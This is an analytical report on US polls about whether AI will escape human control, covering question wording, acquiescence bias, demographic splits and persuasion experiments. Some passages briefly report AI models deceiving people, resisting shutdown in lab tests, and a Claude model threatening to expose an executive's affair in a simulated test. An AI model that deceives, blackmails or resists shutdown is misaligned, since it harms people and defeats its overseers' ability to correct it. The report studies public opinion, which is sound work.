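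Respondents who expect AI to become uncontrollable may still blame people for it. In *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), an Android Central column about the Yahoo poll, Jerry Hildenbrand writes that he would have given mostly the same answers as the majority. But he also insists that "machinery is not intelligent" and expects the damage to come from scammers and others who exploit the technology. If AI does lead to extinction, he concludes, "it's all because of us". A pollster would record his answers as a prediction that humans will lose control of AI, although he describes something closer to misuse.

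Some disasters would also involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, a criminal group might release an AI agent to break into banks and then be unable to stop it. A respondent who fears this has to choose between Quinnipiac's two answers more or less at random.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question does not specify whether the threat would come from the systems themselves or from people using them, so the 73% may include people who fear only that someone will use AI to engineer a plague.

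This is far above the 45% who told YouGov in spring 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Events between the two polls may explain part of the gap, but the wording must explain much of it. Something that "could potentially threaten" human survival might never do any harm, and people can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it while thinking extinction is very unlikely. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer.

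### What people want the government to do

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is the largest figure on control, but it is the least informative about what people expect. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

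People can give that answer without expecting humans to lose control. Someone who is sure that humans will lose control whatever anyone does might not give it, because they see little point in making preventing it a government priority. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned "Terminator", came close to this view when he told the reporters that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve".

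Respondents did not rate every aim as highly important, so their ratings do reveal something about their priorities. Far more people gave a high rating to human control than to promoting innovation (about half) or competing with China (slightly fewer). This matters because competition with China is President Trump's main argument against a slowdown.

Quinnipiac went further and mentioned a drawback in one of its questions. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most people probably don't see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and only 8% said it was too slow. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated,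 and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A tougher test of support would have mentioned giving up something most respondents want, such as cheaper medicine or more jobs.

### Differences between parties and age groups

In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans rated human control of AI as highly important. The parties differ on other questions, but not always in the same direction.

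| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about a decline of human oversight (March 2025) | 86% | 79% |
| Likely that humans won't be able to control AI (October 2025) | 59% | 66% |
| Likely that AI will destroy humanity (October 2025) | 48% | 57% |
| AI risks are "very serious" (September 2026) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | about 75% | about 50% |

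The fourth row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll YouGov ran with The Economist from September 18 to 21. The other rows come from the YouGov, Yahoo/YouGov and AP-NORC polls already described.

In October 2025, 66% of Republicans expected humans to lose control of AI, seven points more than Democrats. That gap could be due to sampling error, since the margin of error for comparing the two groups is roughly eight points. The gap was a little clearer for the answer "very likely", which 30% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats gave. Independents were as likely as Republicans to expect a loss of control (66%).

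*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This included 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters. Trump voters had been slightly ahead, by 55% to 50%, when Yahoo and YouGov asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Both questions are about likelihood, so a difference between predicting disasters and worrying about them can't explain why the order changed. This makes it less plausible that the pattern in the table arises because Republicans are readier to predict disasters and Democrats are readier to worry about them.

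The parties may have changed places over the year. By September 2026 a Republican president was publicly resisting a slowdown, and people often adjust their views to match their party's leaders. The wording could also explain the difference, because a "moderate chance" that AI *could* destroy humanity is a weaker claim than AI being likely to do it, and Democrats may have been more willing to agree with it. Landymore writes that 17% of respondents were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, with Harris and Trump voters evenly split in this group.

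Results by age are similarly inconsistent. In October 2025, 55% of adults under 30 thought humans would probably lose control of AI, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 44, 68% of those aged 45 to 64 and 61% of those 65 or over. The 13-point gap between the under-30s and the 45-to-64 group is larger than sampling error would normally produce. In March 2025, concern about oversight rose steadily with age, from 71% of the under-30s to 87% of people 65 or over. But in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or over about the speed of AI's development. This fits Gallup's finding that young adults turned against AI faster than anyone else between 2025 and 2026. The AP-NORC result is about speed rather than control, though, and no 2026 poll shows whether young adults have also become more likely to expect humans to lose control of AI.

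Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that she expects AI to keep progressing fast "on its own" once it gets going, but that the speed didn't really bother her. If many older people think as Opp does, they could predict rapid change as often as young people do and still worry about it less.

In the Yahoo poll, 63% of men and 62% of women thought humans were likely to lose control of AI, but more women than men (58% to 48%) thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Among people with family incomes below $50,000, 65% expected humans to lose control, compared with 58% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, though that gap could be due to chance.

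### Is the expectation becoming more common?

It is not yet possible to say whether the share of Americans who think humans could lose control of AI is changing. YouGov has asked in four consecutive years whether AI will surpass human intelligence, but none of the questions about control has a comparable series. The October 2025 result is a single reading, and so is Verasight's. The figures of 63% in October 2025, 69% the summer before and 73% in September 2026 can't be treated as a trend, because they come from three pollsters who asked about three different things.

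The nearest thing to a trend is in YouGov's list of concerns. Slightly higher shares were very concerned about particular effects of AI later in 2025 than in March (YouGov, 2025), but this compares only two polls from one year. Other measures of general opinion are mixed. YouGov described concern about AI as rising quickly in September 2026, while Quinnipiac found that the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March.

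In YouGov's polls, worry about extinction and the expectation of AI smarter than humans moved in opposite directions, so rising concern would not prove that more people expect humans to lose control. Expectations about control could have risen or fallen. If Yahoo and YouGov asked another sample of the same size about the same prediction, sampling error alone would not explain a change of about four and a half points or more from 63%.

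## What do people mean when they say AI could get out of control?

In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% of adults said AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, but the pollsters didn't ask what they meant by that. People mean at least four things. Some mean that machines will disobey, for example by ignoring an order to stop or finding a way around it. Some mean that companies or governments will fail to regulate AI, which could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Others mean that people will depend on AI so much that they stop making their own decisions. Others mean a lack of control over their own lives, such as having no say when an employer or a bank uses AI on them.

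Researchers who warn about loss of control mostly mean AI that doesn't follow human instructions, though some would include people becoming irreversibly dependent on AI. Different concerns need different remedies. A reliable off switch would reassure someone who fears AI that ignores instructions, but it wouldn't help a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her shifts, because that software already does what the employer wants.

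Surveys about AI's risks in general provide the best evidence of how common each meaning is. In some, people answered in their own words, and in others they rated dangers the researchers described.

### In people's own words

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey, conducted from June 9 to 15, 2025, of 5,023 adults from its probability-based panel. Of these, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. Pew asked the 1,515 of them who were in one half of the sample for their main reason, then sorted their typed answers into categories, allowing an answer to count in more than one. Human control of AI was mentioned in 17% of the answers, behind the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%) and false information (18%).

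Pew Research Center (2025) divides that 17% into "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%). Pew asked only people who rated the risks as high, so the 17% amounts to about 10% of all adults, and "AI taking over" to about 5%. More people than that may fear a takeover, because Pew asked only for the main reason, 16% of those asked wrote nothing, and people who rated the risks as medium weren't asked.

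Even the 17% includes people who weren't writing about machines escaping human control. Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the category with a response from a man in his sixties, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected the technology to develop faster than laws and policies.

The polling company Civiqs separated the two ideas in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). Between April and August 2025, it asked members of its online panel in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. It analysed 4,565 typed answers and assigned each person to the concern they expressed most strongly.

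| Reason given | Pew | Civiqs |
|---|---|---|
| AI taking over or becoming autonomous | 9% | 8% |
| No control over AI, or too little control and regulation | 8% | 12% |
| Dependence, laziness or less thinking | 22% | 11% |
| False information, including deepfakes | 18% | 29% |
| People using AI for bad purposes | 11% | 14% |
| Job loss | 9% | 9% |

The Civiqs figure for false information combines two categories, one of which also covers identity fraud. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Pew could count a respondent in more than one row. In both surveys, though, fewer than one in ten of the people asked gave a machine takeover as a main reason.

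Dependence came up twice as often in Pew's survey, probably because Pew asked about risks "for society". People losing the ability to think for themselves is clearly a risk to society, but it is a less natural answer to a question about whether a technology is unsafe.

Civiqs assumed in its question that AI is unsafe, and it left out the few people who said it wasn't or who seemed confused. An AI system helped sort the answers, and staff reviewed the result. Civiqs weighted the percentages to represent registered voters, who differ somewhat from adults as a whole. The results count each person in only one category, so they leave out any fear that person mentioned second.

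The answers that Civiqs quotes under "lack of control and regulation" are mostly complaints about people. One respondent wrote that companies were moving too fast in pursuit of profit, and another asked who was monitoring the experts who write the software. These respondents see controlling AI as a regulator's job. Many of the eight in ten adults who told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control may have meant something similar.

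In April 2026, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 members of its panel. The program first asked what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then adapted its later questions to each person's answers, with a limit of 12 questions. Software sorted the interviews into 13 themes, and an interview could fall under several. Long-term existential risk, which included AI escaping human control, came up in 20% of interviews, compared with 32% for corporate responsibility and 19% for governance.

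YouGov says the interviews don't represent the country because participants chose to chat with an AI interviewer. People who distrust AI most were probably less willing to do that. The opening question also invited remarks about companies, so the 32% is hard to compare with the 20%. The existential theme was broad enough to include weapons and shifts in power. YouGov's sample quotation for that theme compares AI's likely impact with that of the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, and doesn't mention control.

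The people who raised existential risk mentioned it 1,383 times, or almost six times each on average. They might care a great deal about it, or the interviewer might have kept asking about it.

People mention disobedient machines even less when asked about the near future. In *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, the polling firm Change Research asked people to describe how AI would change things in the next five years, and the dominant theme by a wide margin was job loss and economic displacement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) found that voters, when made to choose, also tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. The Quinnipiac and CBS News polls described earlier found that people worry more about misuse than about AI causing harm on its own.

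### When researchers describe the danger

People express much more concern about uncontrollable AI when somebody else brings it up. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people to rate their concern about 16 possible dangers, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control (Travis M., *Study Report*). "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, but both averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Only the danger that AI itself might suffer averaged below 2.

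People rated ceding control based on a definition in which AI runs more and more of society while humans have less say over decisions and the future. That is closest to the fear of dependence, and it doesn't involve a machine disobeying. The definition of superintelligence was closer to a takeover, since the AI "gains the power to shape civilization", possibly in harmful ways. But it also included the phrase "hypothetical scenario", which may have made the risk seem less pressing than scams that people hear about every week. Autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human oversight ranked sixth.

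The exact ranks mean little because many neighbouring dangers had overlapping confidence intervals. The top three, however, were clearly ahead of everything below fourth place. Clearer Thinking recruited participants through its own online platform, Positly, rather than by random selection. About three quarters of them said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

People who were more concerned about one danger tended to be more concerned about the others too. The average correlation between ratings was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Much of the concern people report about superintelligence may therefore be a general unease about AI that they would express whatever danger the researchers described.

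Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to explain why concern wasn't higher. Half the participants read a longer description of each danger. The one for superintelligence explained why a machine with a goal might resist being stopped and said this could end all life on Earth. Across the 16 dangers, these participants' average concern was only 0.14 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Travis M. does not report the effect for superintelligence separately, so the longer description could still have mattered for that danger.

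A larger survey found similar levels of support for very different fears. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on online interviews with 2,000 adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" and then judged whether each of several risks was a good reason not to develop it. For AI becoming impossible to control, 66% said it was. For each of two other risks, AI replacing human decision-making and power concentrating in the hands of whoever creates it, 65% said the same. As with YouGov's list of 15 concerns, a majority accepted each item, although people who answer in their own words usually give only one or two concerns.

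The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which it published, presents the survey results as a mandate for caution. The description that respondents read included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", along with the claim that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI as capable as human experts. That forecast is contested, and reading it could easily make the risks seem more urgent. Respondents who called an outcome a good reason not to build the technology also may not expect that outcome to happen.

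Surveys that ask people to type their own answers probably understate how many Americans fear that machines will disobey humans, while surveys that offer a list of concerns probably overstate it. Few people would mention a house fire if asked what bothered them about their home, but most would say yes if asked whether fire concerned them. So the 9% in Pew's survey and the 66% in Bryson Gillette's can both be accurate.

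### Dependence and personal control

Dependence is the more common worry when people answer in their own words, and it is also widespread when they are asked about it directly. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own. The share was 57% among adults under 30 and 46% among those 65 or over.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 39% of people who use chatbots and similar AI models said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers. Only 15% of adults were confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 55% were not. Someone with these worries could agree that humans will lose control of AI without thinking that it would ever refuse an instruction.

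Americans are still reluctant to hand over important decisions to AI, but a little less firmly than before. Pew asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who said no fell from 63% to 54%, the share who were unsure rose from 23% to 33%, and the share who said yes stayed at 13%.

Most Americans also feel they have little control over AI in their own lives. Kennedy and colleagues report that 57% thought they had not too much or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, about the same as a year earlier, but the share who wanted more control over how it is used rose from 55% to 61%. In focus groups held by the Foundation for American Innovation's pollster, young Americans raised a related concern, that AI was shifting power from workers to employers.

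This sense of powerlessness is probably not the main reason people predict that humanity will lose control of AI. It rises steeply with age, from 42% of adults under 30 to 74% of those 65 or over. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll a few months later, the share who expected humans to lose control of AI was only six points higher among people 65 or over than among those under 30, and it peaked in middle age. If people had mainly been describing their own powerlessness, the two age patterns should have been more alike. But the figures come from different samples, and only a survey that asked the same people both questions could settle this.

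### What people know about AI's behaviour now

A person might expect machines to disobey because they have heard that some already do. For the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette asked respondents when AI would be able to do various things, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never". Just under half correctly answered that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer correctly answered that AI systems can already take actions to prevent themselves from being shut down.

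AI models have done both in laboratory tests, though those tests don't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. Someone who knows about the tests could still wrongly answer "never" if they think that deceiving a person requires an intention and that machines have none. But the poll results suggest that in the autumn of 2025, many people who expected AI to become uncontrollable did not base that expectation on cases in which it had already resisted its operators. More people may know about such cases since the warnings of September 2026, but none of the polls from that month repeats the question.

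Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how many of 16 AI abilities they judged correctly. Among high scorers, 77% called AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. Believing that AI can already deceive and resist shutdown raises a person's score, so worried people will tend to score higher, and the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people worry. Low scorers were also less likely to accept benefits as good reasons to build AI. For example, 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may just have had weaker opinions about everything on the questionnaire. In the Clearer Thinking study, self-rated knowledge and overall concern were essentially unrelated.

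### Films, news and chatbots

Few people now think first of robots when they hear the word "AI." In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), people were asked what type of technology came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

Films matter more among people who fear that AI will turn against humanity. Civiqs found that a large number of the respondents in its "autonomous" category mentioned "Terminator", other science fiction, or Skynet, the AI system that attacks humanity in the "Terminator" films. This doesn't prove that the films caused the fear, because nearly everyone knows the story and people may use it to describe an idea they picked up from the news. One respondent made a claim about real AI systems, writing that AI "is already trying to eliminate any limits humans put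 on it", before adding that "Terminator" had ended badly for the humans.

According to Bryson Gillette, Americans' main sources of information about AI are social media, traditional news and science communicators. Using chatbots could also improve or worsen people's opinion of AI. Civiqs found that 72% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives think it is a good thing, compared with 22% of those who don't use it personally. In the Elon survey, 22% of users said that a chatbot had made them feel manipulated. Neither result is about control, and people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. None of these surveys reports whether people with different film, news or AI habits differ in how much they expect machines to disobey. Researchers would need at least that comparison to find out whether those habits lead people to expect disobedience.

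### Does belief in AI consciousness play a part?

People may find it easier to imagine AI disobeying if they think it could have feelings and wishes of its own. Some Civiqs respondents feared that AI would become sentient and then act in its own interests. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, a large minority of Americans said that some AI is already conscious or will be.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had this ability was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. About half the respondents, roughly 400 people, were asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would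 be more dangerous to humanity than those without it; 59% agreed and 14% disagreed.

A machine doesn't need to be conscious to disobey. A program with a goal could work around an order to stop because stopping would prevent it from reaching the goal. But unlike most AI researchers, most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Someone who believes this and is sure that machines will never feel anything has a reason to dismiss the idea of losing control.

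The survey doesn't show how many people reason this way. Respondents who called conscious AI more dangerous could have been thinking of a machine that resents its owners, or of one that people would be reluctant to switch off. None of these surveys reports whether the people who expect AI to become conscious also expect it to escape human control.

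## How firm are these answers?

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of American adults said AI would probably keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". In the same list of predictions, 63% said AI would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least about 24% (61 + 63 − 100) must therefore have called both predictions likely.

The true overlap is probably larger, but the published tables don't break down one answer by the other. If the two answers were unrelated, 38% of adults would have given both (0.61 × 0.63). The overlap could be as high as 61%. Even at the minimum, enough people gave both answers that many respondents may not have had any particular expectation before the pollster asked.

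### Why might someone call both predictions likely?

One possible reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement, or call it likely, regardless of its content. Hill and Roberts (2021), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it with 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories, asked in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly gave respondents either the original statement or one that meant the opposite. If people answered only according to their beliefs, the share rejecting the opposite statement would match the share accepting the original.

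On all but one question, the original statement produced a higher estimate of belief than the opposite statement. The gap was sometimes tiny, but 64% accepted a statement that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, while only 22% rejected the opposite statement. Hill and Roberts suggest that some people agree by default when a question is new to them or they don't know the answer, and many questions about the future of AI are probably like that.

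The "never surpass" prediction is nearly the reverse of the question YouGov asks every spring. In March 2025, 71% of those who gave an opinion on that question expected AI to surpass people or said it already had. Seven months later, only 39% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents called "never surpass" unlikely, although that answer should express much the same belief. If acquiescence caused the whole gap and was equally strong in both directions, which is the assumption behind Hill and Roberts' correction, the real share would be 55%, halfway between the two.

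Acquiescence may not have caused the whole gap, though. The "never surpass" prediction contains two claims, and someone who is sure that AI will keep improving may call the whole statement likely without thinking much about the other claim.

People also don't agree with every statement a survey gives them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a technology can have both kinds of outcome. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would "allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't", so at most that share can have agreed with every statement.

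The results by age in the October 2025 poll also suggest that people's answers depended to some extent on the content of the predictions. Adults under 30 were among the most likely to say that AI would never surpass people (65%) and the least likely to expect a loss of control (55%). Among those aged 45 to 64, the figures were 59% and 68%. If the groups differed mainly in how readily they agree with statements, the same groups should have scored high on both.

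The results by party fit acquiescence better. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among people who call themselves very conservative than among those who call themselves very liberal. In the October poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it "very likely" both that AI would never surpass people (29% to 19%) and that it would become uncontrollable (30% to 21%). But they were no more likely than Democrats to predict that AI would help with problems such as cancer, so a general readiness to agree can't be the only difference between the parties.

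People may also use "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will never surpass human intelligence and a 35% chance that humans will lose control of it might call both somewhat likely without contradiction. Only 22% of respondents called it very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 25% called loss of control very likely, so those two groups needn't overlap. Everyone in the 24% minimum could have answered "somewhat likely" to both.

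Someone may also be confident of both predictions without contradiction. AI could become impossible to control without being smarter than people, for example because it works much faster or because thousands of copies are running at once. Some respondents seem to have imagined an AI that equals people but doesn't surpass them. In the same poll, 64% thought AI would probably be able to do any intellectual task a human can, so at least 25% must have said this while also saying that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

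Pollsters could test these explanations against each other. Yahoo and YouGov could publish a crosstab of the two questions. If many people called both predictions very likely, a loose use of "somewhat likely" couldn't explain their answers. Pollsters could then reverse the wording of each prediction for a random half of a new sample. Acquiescence would make the estimates change with the wording, but they should stay about the same if people really expect an uncontrollable AI that is no smarter than they are.

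Asking for percentages would show how much of the problem comes from vague words. Pollsters could ask a random half of a sample for the chance that AI will surpass people, and the other half for the chance that it never will. If the two averages added up to about 100%, vague wording would be the more likely cause. A total well above 100% would suggest acquiescence, which Hill and Roberts also found when they asked for probabilities. Pollsters could also ask people who call both predictions likely how an AI that isn't smarter than humans would escape their control.

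### How much does the format matter?

YouGov's series about robots asks people to choose between statements, so nobody can say both that robots will be able to surpass human intelligence and that they never will (Our World in Data, *Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans*, 2026). This makes the answers look more consistent than separate ratings would, but someone with no real view can still pick a statement. Hill and Roberts tried multiple-choice versions of some of their questions and found only ambiguous evidence that these reduced acquiescence.

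Comparing the robot series with YouGov's question about AI can't show how much the format matters, because the word "robots" also changes the answers. A direct test would give each format to a random half of the same sample, with the same wording about AI.

The option "it already is" lets people who think AI has already surpassed humans say so. Without it, they would probably have to choose "very likely", and the pollster would count them among people who expect this to happen in the future. But some people who rate today's AI above humans don't seem to choose the option even when they can. Only 10% of Americans chose it in spring 2026, but when YouGov (2026) asked two months later how AI compares with humans at reasoning and thinking, 21% of adults under 45 and 14% of older adults said AI was better.

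Offering "not sure" might have reduced the apparent contradiction in the October 2025 poll. Suppose the 13% of adults who were unsure about AI's effect on humanity earlier in that poll had no view on either prediction and called both likely because they had to pick something. The other 87% would then include 48% of all adults who called "never surpass" likely and 50% who called loss of control likely. At least 11% of all adults (48 + 50 − 87) would still have had an opinion and called both likely, and people without an opinion would account for more than half of the 24%.

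The share of people who say they don't know varies by subject. In its 2018 survey, GovAI found that 10% to 13% didn't know whether AI or robots needed careful management, but about a quarter didn't know whether the technology would create or destroy more jobs. When YouGov asked about AI surpassing people, 15% were unsure in April 2023 and 19% in 2026.

Asking about worry instead of likelihood can change the result even when the same people answer. In an earlier American poll on AI Impacts' list, 67% were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", but only 51% thought it likely that humans wouldn't be able to control it. At least 16% of the sample were therefore concerned about something they didn't call likely.

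Some changes in wording make little difference. In one experiment, GovAI asked different groups whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, and they agreed to about the same extent. In another, about jobs, GovAI randomly gave respondents a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and their answers didn't differ by more than chance would explain. If the same is true of questions about control, adding a deadline might change the answers less than one would expect, perhaps because many people are expressing a general attitude toward AI instead of imagining a particular year. But neither experiment asked about AI surpassing people or escaping control.

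Openly leading questions have larger effects. In a British experiment, YouGov compared a neutral question about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights with two leading ones. Wording that favoured leaving changed the share who wanted to leave by 18 points, and wording that favoured staying changed it by 13. The main polls on AI and control aren't that one-sided, but the experiment suggests how far wording alone can shift opinion on a subject that many people had already heard debated.

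### Had people thought about it before?

By the autumn of 2025, about half of Americans said they had thought about AI's long-term effects on society often or very often, according to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The other half had done so only occasionally or rarely, yet a majority of the whole sample was concerned about those effects. Even people who had thought about them often may not have thought about control, since they could have worried about jobs or schools without considering whether people could switch an AI system off.

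Few people mentioned losing control of AI when Pew Research Center asked them to explain their worries in their own words. Many of the 63% who told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably become uncontrollable may believe it, but it is probably not the first worry that comes to mind for most of them.

In YouGov's yearly polls, the share of Americans who say AI is likely to surpass people has stayed between 54% and 63% since 2023. This doesn't show how firmly individuals hold that view, because YouGov surveys different people each year. If a tenth of Americans changed from "likely" to "unlikely" and another tenth did the opposite, the total would stay the same. Pollsters would need to ask the same people again a few months later to find out how often individuals change their answers.

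### Does human-like language about AI change expectations?

If many people form their answers on the spot, something they have just read might easily influence those answers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this by comparing the answers of people in the United States before and after they read articles about AI. Between January and May 2026, they recruited people without a computer science background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After excluding those who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants. Most were under 40, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans.

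Four groups of participants read seven or eight pages on either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend products and films. Each set of articles had a human-like version and a plain version with the same facts. The human-like version of one article says nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers only to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read three articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which its Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

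Before reading, participants rated their agreement with three statements: that AI can influence people's opinions and decisions, that humans may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. Afterwards they rated three others: that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, that it may cause harm humans can't control, and that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. The table shows average agreement on a five-point scale.

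| Articles | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, but the later statements made much stronger claims, so fewer people would have agreed with them anyway. The fall doesn't mean that reading about AI reassured people. It is more useful to compare the groups with each other, because Hou and colleagues assigned the articles at random and everyone rated the same statements.

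Human-like wording made almost no difference. Agreement was 0.12 points higher than with plain wording for language models and 0.06 points lower for recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues calculated that the combined results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The evidence for language models alone was inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible for them.

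The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large between groups of this size. People who had just read about film suggestions may have had those systems in mind when they judged whether humans could turn AI off. If so, answers to general questions about controlling AI depend partly on which kind of AI people are thinking of.

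Hou and colleagues compared the danger group's answers to the control questions before and after reading the articles, and found the effect inconclusive. But comparing the groups with one another suggests that the danger articles had some effect. All five groups started at almost the same level, and the danger group ended up about 0.2 points higher than people who had read neutral articles about language models. The difference is small on a scale four points wide, and the danger group had only 97 people.

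The danger articles more clearly changed people's general opinion of AI. Hou and colleagues asked about AI's overall effect on society in the same words both times. The average rating became 0.40 points less positive among people who read those articles and slightly more positive in the other four groups. One reading session can therefore make people think worse of AI, at least for a few minutes, while changing their expectations about control much less.

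### Can arguments change people's minds?

People heard a much fuller case that AI could escape human control at a public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. Questions from the audience followed.

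In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They told attendees to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

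The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up only one, from 40–60% to the next. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from each range's midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their probability and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their probability and two lowered it, but that is too few people to conclude much from. If the same is true of the general public, many Americans could still change their answers when they first hear detailed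 arguments.

Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were in their estimates, which pollsters rarely do. Only 17% were very or completely confident beforehand, and 28% were afterwards. The low initial share suggests that even people who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject often regard such numbers as rough guesses.

These results are weak evidence of how an average American would react. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may also have raised their estimates because the speaker had just argued for a high one, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study, so he had a stake in finding that the event was persuasive. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so a higher answer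 could mean more fear of either.

Other research on how information about AI affects people is even less direct. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. The researchers predicted that people would feel less in control after reading that such systems may be hard to assess, to challenge or to stop relying on. But people can feel powerless when a tax office uses AI and still not expect AI to escape human control, so even a large effect wouldn't show that expectations about escape had changed.

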